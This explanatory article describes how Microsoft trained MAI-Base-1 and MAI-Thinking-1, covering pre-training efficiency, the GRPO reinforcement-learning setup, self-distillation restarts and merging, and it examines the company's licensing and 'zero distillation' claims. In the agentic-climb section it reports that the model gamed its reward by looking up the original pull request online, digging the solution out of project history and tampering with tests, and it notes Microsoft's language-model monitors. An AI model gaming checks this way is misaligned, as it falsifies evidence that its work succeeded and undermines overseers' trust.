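Training updated the model's parameters about every 134 million tokens, or roughly 224,000 times over 30 trillion tokens. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped several times early on, mostly on code, when too many tokens went to the same few experts. It recovered on its own each time, and Microsoft did not skip any data or change any settings during the run. The updates gradually shrank, as is normal, but only to a tenth of their peak size rather than the more common hundredth. Microsoft had found that this gave better results after reinforcement learning.

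Pre-training reached 90% "goodput", the time the run would ideally take divided by the time it actually took. Microsoft counted 51 lost hours. If those were the missing 10%, the whole run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from chips running more slowly than usual. Training stopped for 14 hours, and the cluster spent another 6.5 hours repeating work after returning to a saved copy.

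Even when everything ran normally, the chips completed only about 20% of the operations that Nvidia's specifications allow. Goodput does not account for this shortfall, which is measured by utilisation. Sarkar and colleagues multiply goodput by utilisation to estimate what a cluster delivers, which here gives about 18% of the theoretical maximum. Some of the loss came from the model's design, since small experts give each chip less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. When Microsoft moved to 512 experts, utilisation fell from 22% to about 16%, and better software then raised it to 20%.

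Microsoft also gave up some speed to make its training runs repeatable, so that two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce models that are identical to the last bit. It had to add numbers in a fixed order, because computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes, and switch off a feature that speeds up communication between chips. After a breakdown, its engineers could then repeat a few steps and check that the results matched exactly.

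### Mid-training and the 256K context

Microsoft pre-trained the model on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. The first phase of mid-training used another 3.4 trillion tokens in sequences of 65,536, and the second used 150 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144, on half as many chips. All the mid-training text came from the pre-training collection, but Microsoft chose better documents and changed the mix to 55% code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else.

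Microsoft trained on the longest sequences last because the chips process them inefficiently. Experiments on smaller models suggested that this would do no harm. One model was mid-trained on a trillion tokens at a context length of 32K, then on about 100 billion at 256K. It predicted code with 128K of context as well as a model mid-trained on a trillion tokens entirely at 128K. Most of the improvement came in the first 1% to 10% of the extension phase. Microsoft concluded that the model could already use distant information and only had to adjust to positions it had not been trained on.

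In another test, Microsoft put more and more irrelevant text between two related passages. The ordinary model became worse at predicting the second passage as the distance grew, while the extended model's score hardly changed. These experiments suggested that even shorter phases would have been enough. Microsoft used longer phases because it was less sure how the context length would affect later training.

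### Why train a model this size for so long?

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. For MAI-Base-1's pre-training, this gives:

6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Mid-training brings the total to about 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate omits some of the attention computation, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The run was far from the largest of its time. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many as MAI-Base-1's pre-training used.

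MAI-Base-1 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 for each of its 34.7 billion active parameters. That is far more than the best-known rule of thumb recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that rule to the 2022 Chinchilla experiments, in which about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. With the compute used for MAI-Base-1, the rule would call for a dense model of about 228 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens.

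Such a model would be expensive to use, because generating each token would take more than six times as much arithmetic as it does with 34.7 billion active parameters. The developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so if a model is popular, the savings from making it smaller can exceed the cost of a lot of extra training. Microsoft gives this reason for its choice, saying it wanted a relatively compact model for heavy use. Meta went further with Llama 3 8B, which it trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

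The argument is stronger for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and one correct answer is enough. In tests on more than 100 models, the researchers found that when the compute for those attempts is included, the best choice is a much smaller model trained for much longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters and made separate attempts instead of writing one long chain of thought, so the study supports Microsoft's direction more than its exact figure.

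Chinchilla's figure of 20 tokens per parameter also comes from dense models, so comparing MAI-Base-1 with it probably exaggerates how unusual the model is. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the best number of tokens per active parameter rises as a model gains experts. Microsoft puts the best range for its own design at roughly 100 to 200, so MAI-Base-1's 865 is between four and nine times the ratio that would use training compute most efficiently.

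The total number of parameters also matters. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), reasoning accuracy was highest at about 20 training tokens per total parameter and fell at higher and lower ratios. MAI-Base-1 had about 31, not far from that peak, so training the same network for much longer might have brought limited benefits for reasoning. In the same experiments, recall of facts kept improving with more parameters per training token.

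### How the base model compared

Microsoft compared MAI-Base-1 with other developers' base models on four collections of unpublished text. It measured bits per byte, a version of log-perplexity that adjusts for differences between tokenizers. Lower scores are better. MAI-Base-1 did better on all four collections than Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 4 31B, which have roughly similar numbers of active parameters. On scientific text, it scored 0.398, while Kimi K2, the closest of the three, scored 0.404. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters as MAI-Base-1, did better than it on all four and scored 0.394 on the scientific text.

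The comparison probably favors MAI-Base-1 slightly. The four collections belong to the suite that Microsoft used to choose the model's design and data mixture. The model had not trained on them, but over five generations Microsoft had made choices that improved its scores on them, and Microsoft's competitors had not. One of the four was the source code of Microsoft's training software.

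## How did MAI-Thinking-1 learn to reason and write software?

MAI-Base-1 could continue a text. Microsoft then taught it to work through a problem before answering, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which software or an AI judge scored the model's attempts. Microsoft calls a long run of this training a climb. It ran separate climbs for science and mathematics, for software and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then merged the three resulting models into one.

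### Starting without examples of reasoning

Microsoft AI began from a mid-trained checkpoint that had seen no chains of thought written by another reasoning model. Many developers train on such text first, a step called a "cold start". At first, Microsoft AI prompted the model to write out its thinking and then its answer, using a short instruction from the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on its R1 model.

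Microsoft concedes that imitation is faster, but objects in Microsoft AI's launch post that a model trained this way stays bound by decisions its teacher's developers made and copes badly with unfamiliar tasks. This objection is a design principle rather than an experimental result, and there is some evidence against it. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a base model trained on a small number of distilled examples did better than the same model trained by reinforcement learning from scratch. The distilled model also tried more approaches and commented more on its own thinking.

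The French company Mistral skipped the cold start a year before Microsoft, in *Magistral* (2025), but it started from a model that already followed instructions. Microsoft started from a rawer model, so it had to train for much longer, and keeping training stable for that long became its main technical problem.

### How a group of attempts becomes an update

Microsoft adapted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity:

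J(θ) = E[ (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ min( rᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for an average over problems and groups of attempts.
- i numbers the attempts, t numbers the tokens within an attempt, and N is the total number of tokens in all the attempts.
- rᵢₜ is the probability the current model gives to token t of attempt i, divided by the probability that token had when the model wrote the attempt. It moves away from 1 as training changes the model.
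- Aᵢ is the advantage, which measures how attempt i did relative to its group. If Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, then Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- clip replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. ε sets how far the limits are from 1.

The reward itself has three parts. With Microsoft AI's usual settings, it is:

R = R_task + 0.5·R_lang − 0.25·p·(length / maximum length)

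For a mathematics problem, R_task might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_lang starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the chain of thought, down to zero. Microsoft added R_lang because the model had begun mixing languages as its reasoning grew longer, which coincided with unstable training. The last part depends on p, the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, and penalises long answers more on easy problems than on hard ones.

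Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, all in English, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Two of them are right, so p is 0.5.

| Attempt | Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2,000 | 1.469 | +1.06 |
| B | Right | 6,000 | 1.406 | +0.94 |
| C | Wrong | 4,000 | 0.438 | −0.94 |
| D | Wrong | 8,000 | 0.375 | −1.06 |

Attempt A's reward is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 × (2,000 / 8,000) = 1.469. The group's mean is 0.922 and its standard deviation is 0.517, so A's advantage is (1.469 − 0.922) / 0.517 = 1.06. Training makes the tokens in A and B more likely and those in C and D less likely, with slightly more weight on each token in A than in B. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training discourages a sound step in C along with the mistake that made the answer wrong. The method relies on such errors averaging out over many attempts.

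The clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Microsoft set ε to 0.6 and changed the upper limit from 1 + ε to 1/(1 − ε), which gives limits of 0.4 and 2.5. For tokens that start with a probability of 10%, training stops raising the probability at 25% in attempt A and stops lowering it at 4% in attempt D.

With GRPO, a model learns little from a problem it always or never solves, because the attempts barely differ in reward. Microsoft therefore had the model try each problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 12 times. For each remaining problem, the model generated a group of 128 attempts, and Microsoft trained it only on groups with a success rate between 10% and 80%.

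### Keeping the climb stable

During reinforcement learning, a model's attempts can become so alike that it stops finding better ones, but too much randomness also ruins a run. Researchers measure this randomness as entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token. Microsoft AI set an entropy target of 0.3 and adjusted the upper clipping limit after every step. When entropy fell below the target, the company raised the limit by 0.25, up to a maximum of 5, so that unlikely tokens in successful attempts could gain probability faster. When entropy was too high, it lowered the limit again. This worked better than adding an entropy bonus to the objective.

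Ordinary GRPO also leaves some ratios unclipped. If a token from a failed attempt has become much more likely since the model wrote it, its ratio can be enormous, and so can the resulting update. Microsoft capped all ratios at 50, which made such large updates rarer.

Large ratios are a particular danger when the model being trained differs slightly from the one that wrote the attempts. Rocket, Microsoft's in-house software for reinforcement learning, uses separate chips for writing attempts and for training on them. Its largest run used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4,096 for writing attempts and 768 for training. Training continues while the slowest attempts finish. The training chips send out new parameters after every five updates, and Rocket discards any attempt from a version more than 40 updates old.

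Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that overlapping the two jobs continuously made training more efficient and barely changed the score the model would eventually reach. They used a much smaller model than MAI-Thinking-1 and got the best results with a lag of at most eight updates. Microsoft accepted a lag five times as long to keep its chips busy.

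The two sets of chips also run different software, which rounds numbers differently and produces slightly different probabilities for the same token. Over a chain of thought with tens of thousands of tokens, these differences can ruin a training run. Khatri and colleagues reduced them by using more precise arithmetic in their model's last layer, which raised the success rate the model was on course to reach from 52% to 61%.

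Microsoft used the same 16-bit number format for writing attempts and for training on them, and had the training chips reuse the experts chosen when the model wrote each attempt. When writing, the model chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 97% of the probability. The training chips had to ignore the excluded tokens too, or training could collapse within a few steps.

Long attempts use a lot of compute, and a weak model rarely benefits from them, so Microsoft first capped attempts at 8,000 tokens. It then doubled the cap in stages to 128,000, where it dropped the length penalty. *Magistral* describes a similar schedule that ended at 32,000.

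When a job runs on thousands of chips, some fail regularly. Rocket restarts faulty servers and sends their unfinished requests to other servers, so a breakdown slows the job but doesn't lose the attempts. Microsoft has since used Rocket for the three-trillion-parameter MAI Base 2, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*. Rocket's scale is no longer unusual. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on clusters of 10,000 accelerators, also for a model with three trillion parameters.

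### Restarting from the model's own work

Some early runs collapsed anyway. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often did not help, because the parameters were damaged long before the scores dropped. Microsoft AI used self-distillation instead. It collected attempts that the model had written during reinforcement learning, trained a mid-trained checkpoint to imitate them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there.

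About a million traces were enough for the new model to match the old one. Using many more gave little benefit and risked leaving the new model with too narrow a range of behaviour to improve further. The choice of traces mattered too:

- Traces from very early in the climb made the new model worse, but traces from the final checkpoint alone also gave weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed. A spread of later checkpoints worked best.
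- For the same number of tokens, more problems were better than more attempts at each problem.
- Traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as correct ones. Microsoft had plenty of correct ones and used only those.

Microsoft also used these restarts to rebalance the experts. Reinforcement learning covers a narrow range of material, so the model tends to send too many tokens to the same experts during it, but a strong penalty for imbalance disrupted the training. So Microsoft made the penalty a thousand times stronger during self-distillation than during reinforcement learning, and the improved balance carried over.

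Self-distillation also let Microsoft move a climb to a newer base model without starting again, as it did during the STEM climb. The claim that the model learned to reason from scratch therefore applies only to Microsoft's programme as a whole, which had no outside teacher. The first climb began without reasoning traces, but later base models got a considerable head start from traces produced by earlier MAI models.

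### The STEM climb

The longest reinforcement learning run covered mathematics, science and competitive programming, using problems that the model answers in a single response. Microsoft AI gathered more than 5 million questions with known answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and outside suppliers. Mathematics made up 58.5% of them, physics 13.2% and chemistry 10.9%.

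Many of the questions needed rewriting before a computer could mark them reliably. A third asked for a proof, which is hard to check automatically, and another tenth were multiple-choice, which a model can guess. Microsoft used a language model to turn most of these into questions with a single open answer. It ran each conversion three times and dropped questions whose results differed.

Wrong answer keys were another danger, since they would train the model to make mistakes. Microsoft had four models of different strengths attempt every question. If the strongest model rarely reached the official answer, an AI judge compared that answer with the model's most common one, without being told which was official. Microsoft dropped the question if the judge preferred the model's answer. The check probably also removed some hard questions whose official answers were right, because the judge could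 prefer a wrong answer that the model often gave.

During training, a symbolic mathematics program or an AI judge compared the model's final answer with the answer key. For programming, Microsoft had another 160,000 competition problems in 17 languages and ran the model's code against tests with time and memory limits. None of these checks covered the reasoning, so a lucky guess earned the same task reward as a careful derivation.

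### The agentic climb

Writing software for an existing project takes many steps. In the agentic climb, the model repeatedly requested an action and saw the result before choosing the next one, until it stopped or reached a limit on steps, context or time. For software tasks, it had only two tools. One ran commands in Bash, a standard Linux command line, and the other edited files by replacing an exact piece of text. Microsoft AI used the same GRPO objective as before, giving every token the model wrote during the task the same advantage.

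The tasks came from pull requests on GitHub, which are proposals to change a project's code. Microsoft kept only accepted changes that touched fewer than 15 files, included new or altered tests and were linked to a reported issue. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project as it had been before the change.

| Stage | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests collected | 102 million |
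| Suitable changes linked to an issue | 4.87 million |
| Project builds and runs | 2.08 million |
| Tests can tell the broken version from the repaired one | 745,452 |
| Task works reliably in the training system | 265,617 |

At least one test had to fail before the programmer's change and pass after it. To earn the reward, the model had to make those tests pass without breaking any that already passed. It could not see the new tests while it worked, so if the original issue was vague, such as a request to "fix things", it would have to guess what they required. Microsoft used another AI agent to find such tasks and rewrite their descriptions. The company also built new tasks from projects that ran properly but had poor descriptions or tests.

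The model cheated by searching the internet for the original pull request, looking for the solution in the project's stored history, and tampering with tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted all history after the starting point, and restored the test files before grading. It acknowledges that some methods, such as altering the testing software itself, remain hard to block, and it used language models to watch for them.

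Training also included office and customer-service tasks, such as booking travel or managing stock, in simulated systems that often had more than 50 tools. Microsoft automatically generated over 150 of these systems and 130,000 tasks. Some tasks listed unneeded tools to discourage the model from calling tools by habit.

Microsoft also mixed STEM problems into the agentic climb. These problems made training more stable and improved the model's software work, but the software tasks did not improve its performance on STEM problems.

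### What "log-linear" improvement means

Microsoft AI describes its climbs as "log-linear" over thousands of steps. This means that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points:

S = S₀ + b·log₂(C / C₀)

S is the score after an amount of training C, S₀ is the score at a starting amount C₀, and b is the number of points gained each time training doubles. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 40% after 1,000 steps and 50% after 2,000 would need 4,000 steps to reach 60% and 8,000 to reach 70%. The scores form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, but each additional point takes more training than the last.

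Microsoft charted the STEM climb on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition, and on hard, recent problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. It charted the agentic climb on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All three charts show how often the model succeeded on a single attempt. Microsoft smoothed the two STEM curves by averaging over three neighbouring checkpoints. A more detailed chart of the STEM climb shows sudden drops where runs collapsed, followed by restarts from self-distillation. The collapses became less frequent as Microsoft improved its methods.

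Some of the rise in the STEM curve may have come from better pre-training rather than reinforcement learning, because Microsoft changed the base model along the way.

A percentage also can't rise in a straight line forever, and the finished model's 97.0% on AIME 2025 left almost no room. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted their results with an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

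R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the curve closely predicted the next 50,000.

The middle of an S-shaped curve looks much like a straight line, so a good log-linear fit is little help in judging how near the ceiling is. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both formulas on two runs. Up to step 200, the formulas were often almost impossible to tell apart. When the runs continued to step 350, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the one on mathematics and code began to level off, and the log-linear formula predicted scores that were too high. Microsoft's charts are good evidence that its training kept working for a long time, but they can't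 show how much more the same recipe would improve the model.

### How the written reasoning changed

Microsoft AI published extracts from the model's chains of thought at weaker and stronger stages of training. One problem, from AIME 2024, is to find the sum of three values of k that give a certain function its minimum at exactly two positive points. The weaker model guesses where those points might be from numbers in the question, writes "Not sure, but maybe this is possible", and answers 704. The stronger one derives four candidates for k (8, 32, 200 and 512) and tests each. It rejects 512, which puts one of the two points below zero, and adds the other three to get the right answer, 240.

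On another problem, about placing chips on a grid, the stronger model finds that an example contradicts its general argument. It writes "Wait, let's re-examine that argument" and checks its formula on a grid with a single cell. The weaker model makes a mistake about the empty grid and never returns to it.

Software work changed in a similar way. Given the same task, a weaker version listed its edits and said it had met all the requirements, while a stronger one ran the project's tests and rechecked the requirements. Microsoft also reports that stronger versions read more of a project before changing anything, whereas weaker ones got stuck on details such as matching tabs and spaces. The extracts for this last comparison come from different tasks, so it is less convincing. Microsoft chose all the extracts as illustrations, so they do not show how common any of these habits became.

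It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning creates such habits or makes existing ones more frequent. Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each version answered 240 questions 16 times each. The trained version used fewer distinct strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear in 16 tries. Microsoft's climbs ran for many times more steps, which gave rare strategies more chance to spread.

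### Merging three specialists

The third climb trained a specialist in helpfulness and safety, with rewards based partly on human preferences. Separate climbs let Microsoft's teams work in parallel, but customers needed a single model. Microsoft AI merged the specialists by training one model to imitate the answers of all three, much as it had done in self-distillation. It took STEM and software traces from several checkpoints, favouring later ones, and filtered the helpfulness and safety answers more strictly for style and structure.

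Examples in the mixture varied widely in length. STEM and competitive coding supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, while helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples and just 2% of the tokens, so the average example in the first group was about 26 times as long as one in the second. Microsoft found that it had to balance the number of examples, and that the large share of STEM tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety.

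According to Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's publication, Microsoft's method is closer to the recipe for DeepSeek's R1 than to the one for its later V4. In the newer alternative, on-policy distillation, the merged model writes its own attempts and the specialists guide it token by token. Microsoft's method is simpler, but at that stage the merged model learns only from what the specialists wrote, and its own mistakes are not corrected.

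A short final round of reinforcement learning produced MAI-Thinking-1. The merged model had already learned to reason from the specialists' traces, although *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes it as learning this in the final round. That round was mainly meant to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. Microsoft kept a small share of STEM and coding problems in it because without them the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning.

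## What do "clean data" and "no distillation" mean here?

Microsoft told companies they could trust MAI-Thinking-1's origins because it had trained the model on licensed data and had not distilled it from another developer's model. Microsoft's documents largely support the claim about distillation for MAI-Thinking-1, though less clearly for the coding and image models. The licensing claim is weaker because most of the training text came from public web pages and code, and the technical report describes commercial agreements only for the datasets Microsoft bought.

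In the Microsoft AI keynote, Suleyman treated the two claims as one, telling developers that "zero distillation" was critical because it meant the model had a "clean and commercially licenced data lineage". Avoiding distillation does remove one source of doubt, because a distilled model picks up some of what its teacher learned from data the student's developer may know nothing about. But it doesn't show whether Microsoft had permission to use the pages it collected itself.

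### Where the text came from

Microsoft AI's technical report describes the pre-training data as a mixture of "publicly available and licensed human-generated data". It included web pages, public code, books, journals and datasets bought from other companies. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, names Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia as large public sources. It identifies Microsoft's crawler as Bingbot, which also collects pages for the Bing search engine. The crawled pages date from February 2024 to December 2025. Microsoft ticked "Yes" when asked whether the data includes anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

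Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Microsoft also excludes pages behind paywalls and passwords, as well as sites on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for piracy and counterfeiting.

Microsoft checks ownership and usage rights for the datasets it buys, but the contracts are confidential. It withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". The data summary shows that Microsoft licensed some of these datasets from rightsholders or their representatives and got others from third parties such as data brokers. Microsoft gives no figure for either group.

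*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* nevertheless reports that Microsoft pre-trained "primarily on licensed material". The published mixture doesn't support this in the ordinary sense of "licensed". More than half of the training tokens were code, and only 3.1% came from books and journals, where many of the paid licences would probably be. The statement could be true only if "licensed" includes the open-source licences that many programmers attach to their code.

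After pre-training, Microsoft also used conversations from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out. These provided prompts for reinforcement learning and data for the models that score answers. MAI-Thinking-1 generated its own replies to those prompts, and Microsoft did not train it to copy the logged replies. The data summary covers the version released in the EU on 12 August, which was trained on data collected as late as July, so some details may not apply to the June preview.

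### What "licensed" can mean for a web page

A licence is permission from the rights owner. It can be a contract, as when a publisher sells access to its archive, or an open licence that gives everyone permission on stated terms. Most web pages come with neither kind of licence.

WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026) pointed out that obeying robots.txt is not the same as having a licence. The file lets a website's owner refuse crawling, but an owner who never wrote one has not agreed to anything. The website's owner also may not own the text. For example, a novelist whose chapter someone else has posted on a forum does not control the forum's robots.txt.

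Because Microsoft uses Bingbot for both search and AI training, an owner who blocks it completely also keeps it from indexing the site for search. An owner who wants search traffic without AI training has to use controls in the code of each page, which Microsoft says it also respects. Microsoft checks robots.txt as the file stood when it accessed the pages for training, so an owner who refuses later can't remove what a finished model has learned.

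Common Crawl does not solve the problem, because its terms grant no rights to the pages it stores, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. Press reports on the launch often mentioned 24.2 billion Common Crawl pages, which was the count before quality filters left about 2.8 billion in the general web collection.

Many public projects on GitHub have an open-source licence, which often requires anyone who copies the code to keep the author's copyright notice. Lawyers disagree about whether such conditions apply to training a model. Other projects have no licence, so their authors keep all rights even though anyone can read the code. Neither the technical report's section on licensing nor the data summary mentions selecting projects by licence.

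Developers can train a model entirely on text they have clear permission to use. *The Common Pile v0.1 (2025)* illustrates this stricter meaning of "licensed" with an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and training budget. Those Llama models date from 2023 and are far smaller than MAI-Thinking-1, so the experiment doesn't show that Microsoft could have built its model this way.

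Training on unlicensed text may still be legal. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*, Microsoft is probably relying on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. WinBuzzer reports that the US Copyright Office did not rule out fair use for AI training but rejected a blanket exemption for commercial systems trained on large copyrighted collections. The EU has an exception that allows text and data mining unless rightsholders opt out, and Microsoft treats robots.txt as one way to opt out. If Microsoft relies on either exception, it is still using the text without a licence.

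Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer who attended Build, asked on launch day whether Microsoft had built the first generally useful coding models not trained on "an unlicensed dump of the web". After reading the technical report, he added that it had not, and that the data had "the same licensing problems as all of the other major LLMs". The Decoder objected that relying on robots.txt puts the burden on site owners, and compared it to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in. None of the articles by Willison, The Decoder and WinBuzzer quotes a copyright lawyer.

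The critics are right about the word "licensed", but Microsoft's exclusions still have some legal value, especially the ban on piracy sites. *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*, an article in the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery, describes a $1.5 billion settlement, nearing final approval in May 2026, between Anthropic and a class of authors. A federal court had found that storing pirated books to train models was not fair use, although training on lawfully acquired copies could be. The source of a developer's books can therefore matter a great deal, and Microsoft doesn't name its suppliers.

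### How Microsoft changed its wording

On 8 June, six days after the launch, Microsoft updated several of its posts. The table compares the original and updated wording of Suleyman's launch post and the posts for the two text models.

| Post and subject | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post, on all seven models | "hill-climbing from the bottom with zero distillation" | "We don't distill from other labs" |
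| Launch post, on how the laboratory works | "We train from scratch" | "We train our reasoning models from scratch" |
| Launch post, on the laboratory's datasets | "clean and appropriately licensed" | No change |
| MAI-Thinking-1 post | "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data" | "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash post | "clean and appropriately licensed data" | "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data" |

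The new distillation sentence rules out only distillation from other laboratories' models, so Microsoft could have used its own. The claim about training from scratch no longer covers the image and speech models, but that doesn't mean Microsoft built them on another company's model.

Microsoft removed both uses of "licensed" from the Microsoft AI post on MAI-Thinking-1, along with a statement that it had excluded AI-generated content from pre-training. But the updated launch post still denied relying on "unlicensed or opaque data", and the keynote transcript still contained "commercially licenced" in September.

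Microsoft marked the posts with the date of the update but gave no reason for the changes, and it doesn't appear to have explained them elsewhere. It had already made smaller edits to the launch post by 4 June. It changed the coding model's "5 billion parameters" to "5 billion active parameters". In the 2 June version, it had also claimed "parity" between MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in human ratings, which it changed to a preference for MAI-Thinking-1.

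Customers can't easily test the replacement word, "traceable". Microsoft may be able to trace each document to its source, but outsiders can't as long as the list of datasets is secret. Even the EU data summary describes the most heavily crawled sites by type, such as "document-sharing services" and "news outlets", without naming them.

Vague summaries are common in the industry. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, evaluated 38 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Its *MAI Image 2* gave Microsoft's summary for an earlier image model a C+ and a D+. AIAL published the wider assessment five days before Microsoft released the summary for MAI-Thinking-1.

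### What other companies' models did

Microsoft chose not to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1 on any text written by language models, and tried to remove such text from the web pages it had collected. According to passages of the technical report that Willison quotes, Microsoft scored pages with its own detector of AI-written text, inspected suspicious sites by hand and dropped those with a lot of it. The report describes this only as "an effort", which is realistic because the crawl ran until three years after ChatGPT's release, so some text from other companies' chatbots probably got through.

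Language models helped choose the training text but could not add to it. Alibaba's Qwen helped find near-duplicates, and Kili Technology, which sells training-data services, reports that Microsoft also used Qwen to rate the quality of code. A model used as a filter affects which text the new model is trained on, but the new model doesn't learn to imitate the filter's answers, so this isn't distillation in the usual sense.

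Microsoft later used distillation with its own models as teachers. It restarted the reinforcement learning runs with self-distillation, and the data summary also lists internal teacher models for mathematics, science and software engineering, as well as one that wrote chains of thought for human-written answers. Microsoft also distilled another model's reasoning about safety. Louis-François Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, also notes that the distillation claim is narrow for this reason. Microsoft states that it used no publicly available general-purpose model to create outputs for "direct training". That fits the narrower claim of no distillation from third parties, but not a literal reading of "zero distillation".

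The original launch post applied the phrase "zero distillation" to all seven models, and Microsoft's summaries for two of them list OpenAI models among the tools used to prepare their data.

| MAI model | Outside models | What they did | Did the MAI model train on their output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Qwen | Found similar documents | No |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and others | Labelled and sorted data, and wrote descriptions of public code | Unclear for the descriptions |
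| MAI-Image-2.5 | GPT-4o and others | Wrote captions for images | Yes |

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gives the code descriptions as an example of how outside models supported "training data preparation". If Microsoft trained the coding model on those descriptions, rather than only using them to sort the code, it trained the model on text written by OpenAI's models. The updated version of Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) still claims no distillation from third-party models. According to Microsoft AI's model card, much of the model's later training material was also synthetic, including about 2 million practice tasks. The data summary, however, attributes the code-specific training sets to internal models.

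The image model is a clearer case. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), last updated two days before the keynote, describes "extensive recaptioning" by models that can interpret pictures. GPT-4o captioned only about 1,000 of the more than one billion images. The summary doesn't name the other captioning models, but describes the models that generated the synthetic data as open-source or licensed by Microsoft. The datasets Microsoft bought also included synthetic captions and, on one reading of an ambiguous sentence in the summary, synthetic images.

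Captions teach an image model which words go with which pictures, not how to do what GPT-4o does, so many researchers wouldn't call this distillation. But it is still training on another model's output, and customers couldn't have known that from the phrase "zero distillation".

### Does imitation hold a model back?

Microsoft AI objects that a model that imitates another stays tied to its teacher's design choices. It also argues that developers who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand its behaviour or "credibly improve it". For example, if a distilled model refuses harmless requests, its developer may not know whether the refusals come from the teacher or from the developer's own training.

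The case for distilling is that a student model can learn in one round of training what its teacher discovered over thousands of steps of trial and error. Its developer can then improve it further with reinforcement learning. Microsoft's restarts from self-distillation worked this way, so imitation by itself did not prevent the model from improving further.

The success of those restarts weakens the general argument against imitation more than it weakens the argument about control. When Microsoft distils from its own model, it knows the teacher's training data and can change it, whereas it doesn't know a rival's data or the decisions behind that model's behaviour. But Microsoft hasn't published a comparison between MAI-Thinking-1 and the same base model distilled from an outside teacher, so it is unclear how much steerability or performance the extra work gained.

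Avoiding OpenAI's outputs may also have helped Microsoft contractually, because the October 2025 agreement limits the computing power Microsoft can use if it develops AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft did not give this as a reason, and the published terms don't specify whether training on a model's outputs would count as using that intellectual property.

### Why a buyer's lawyers care

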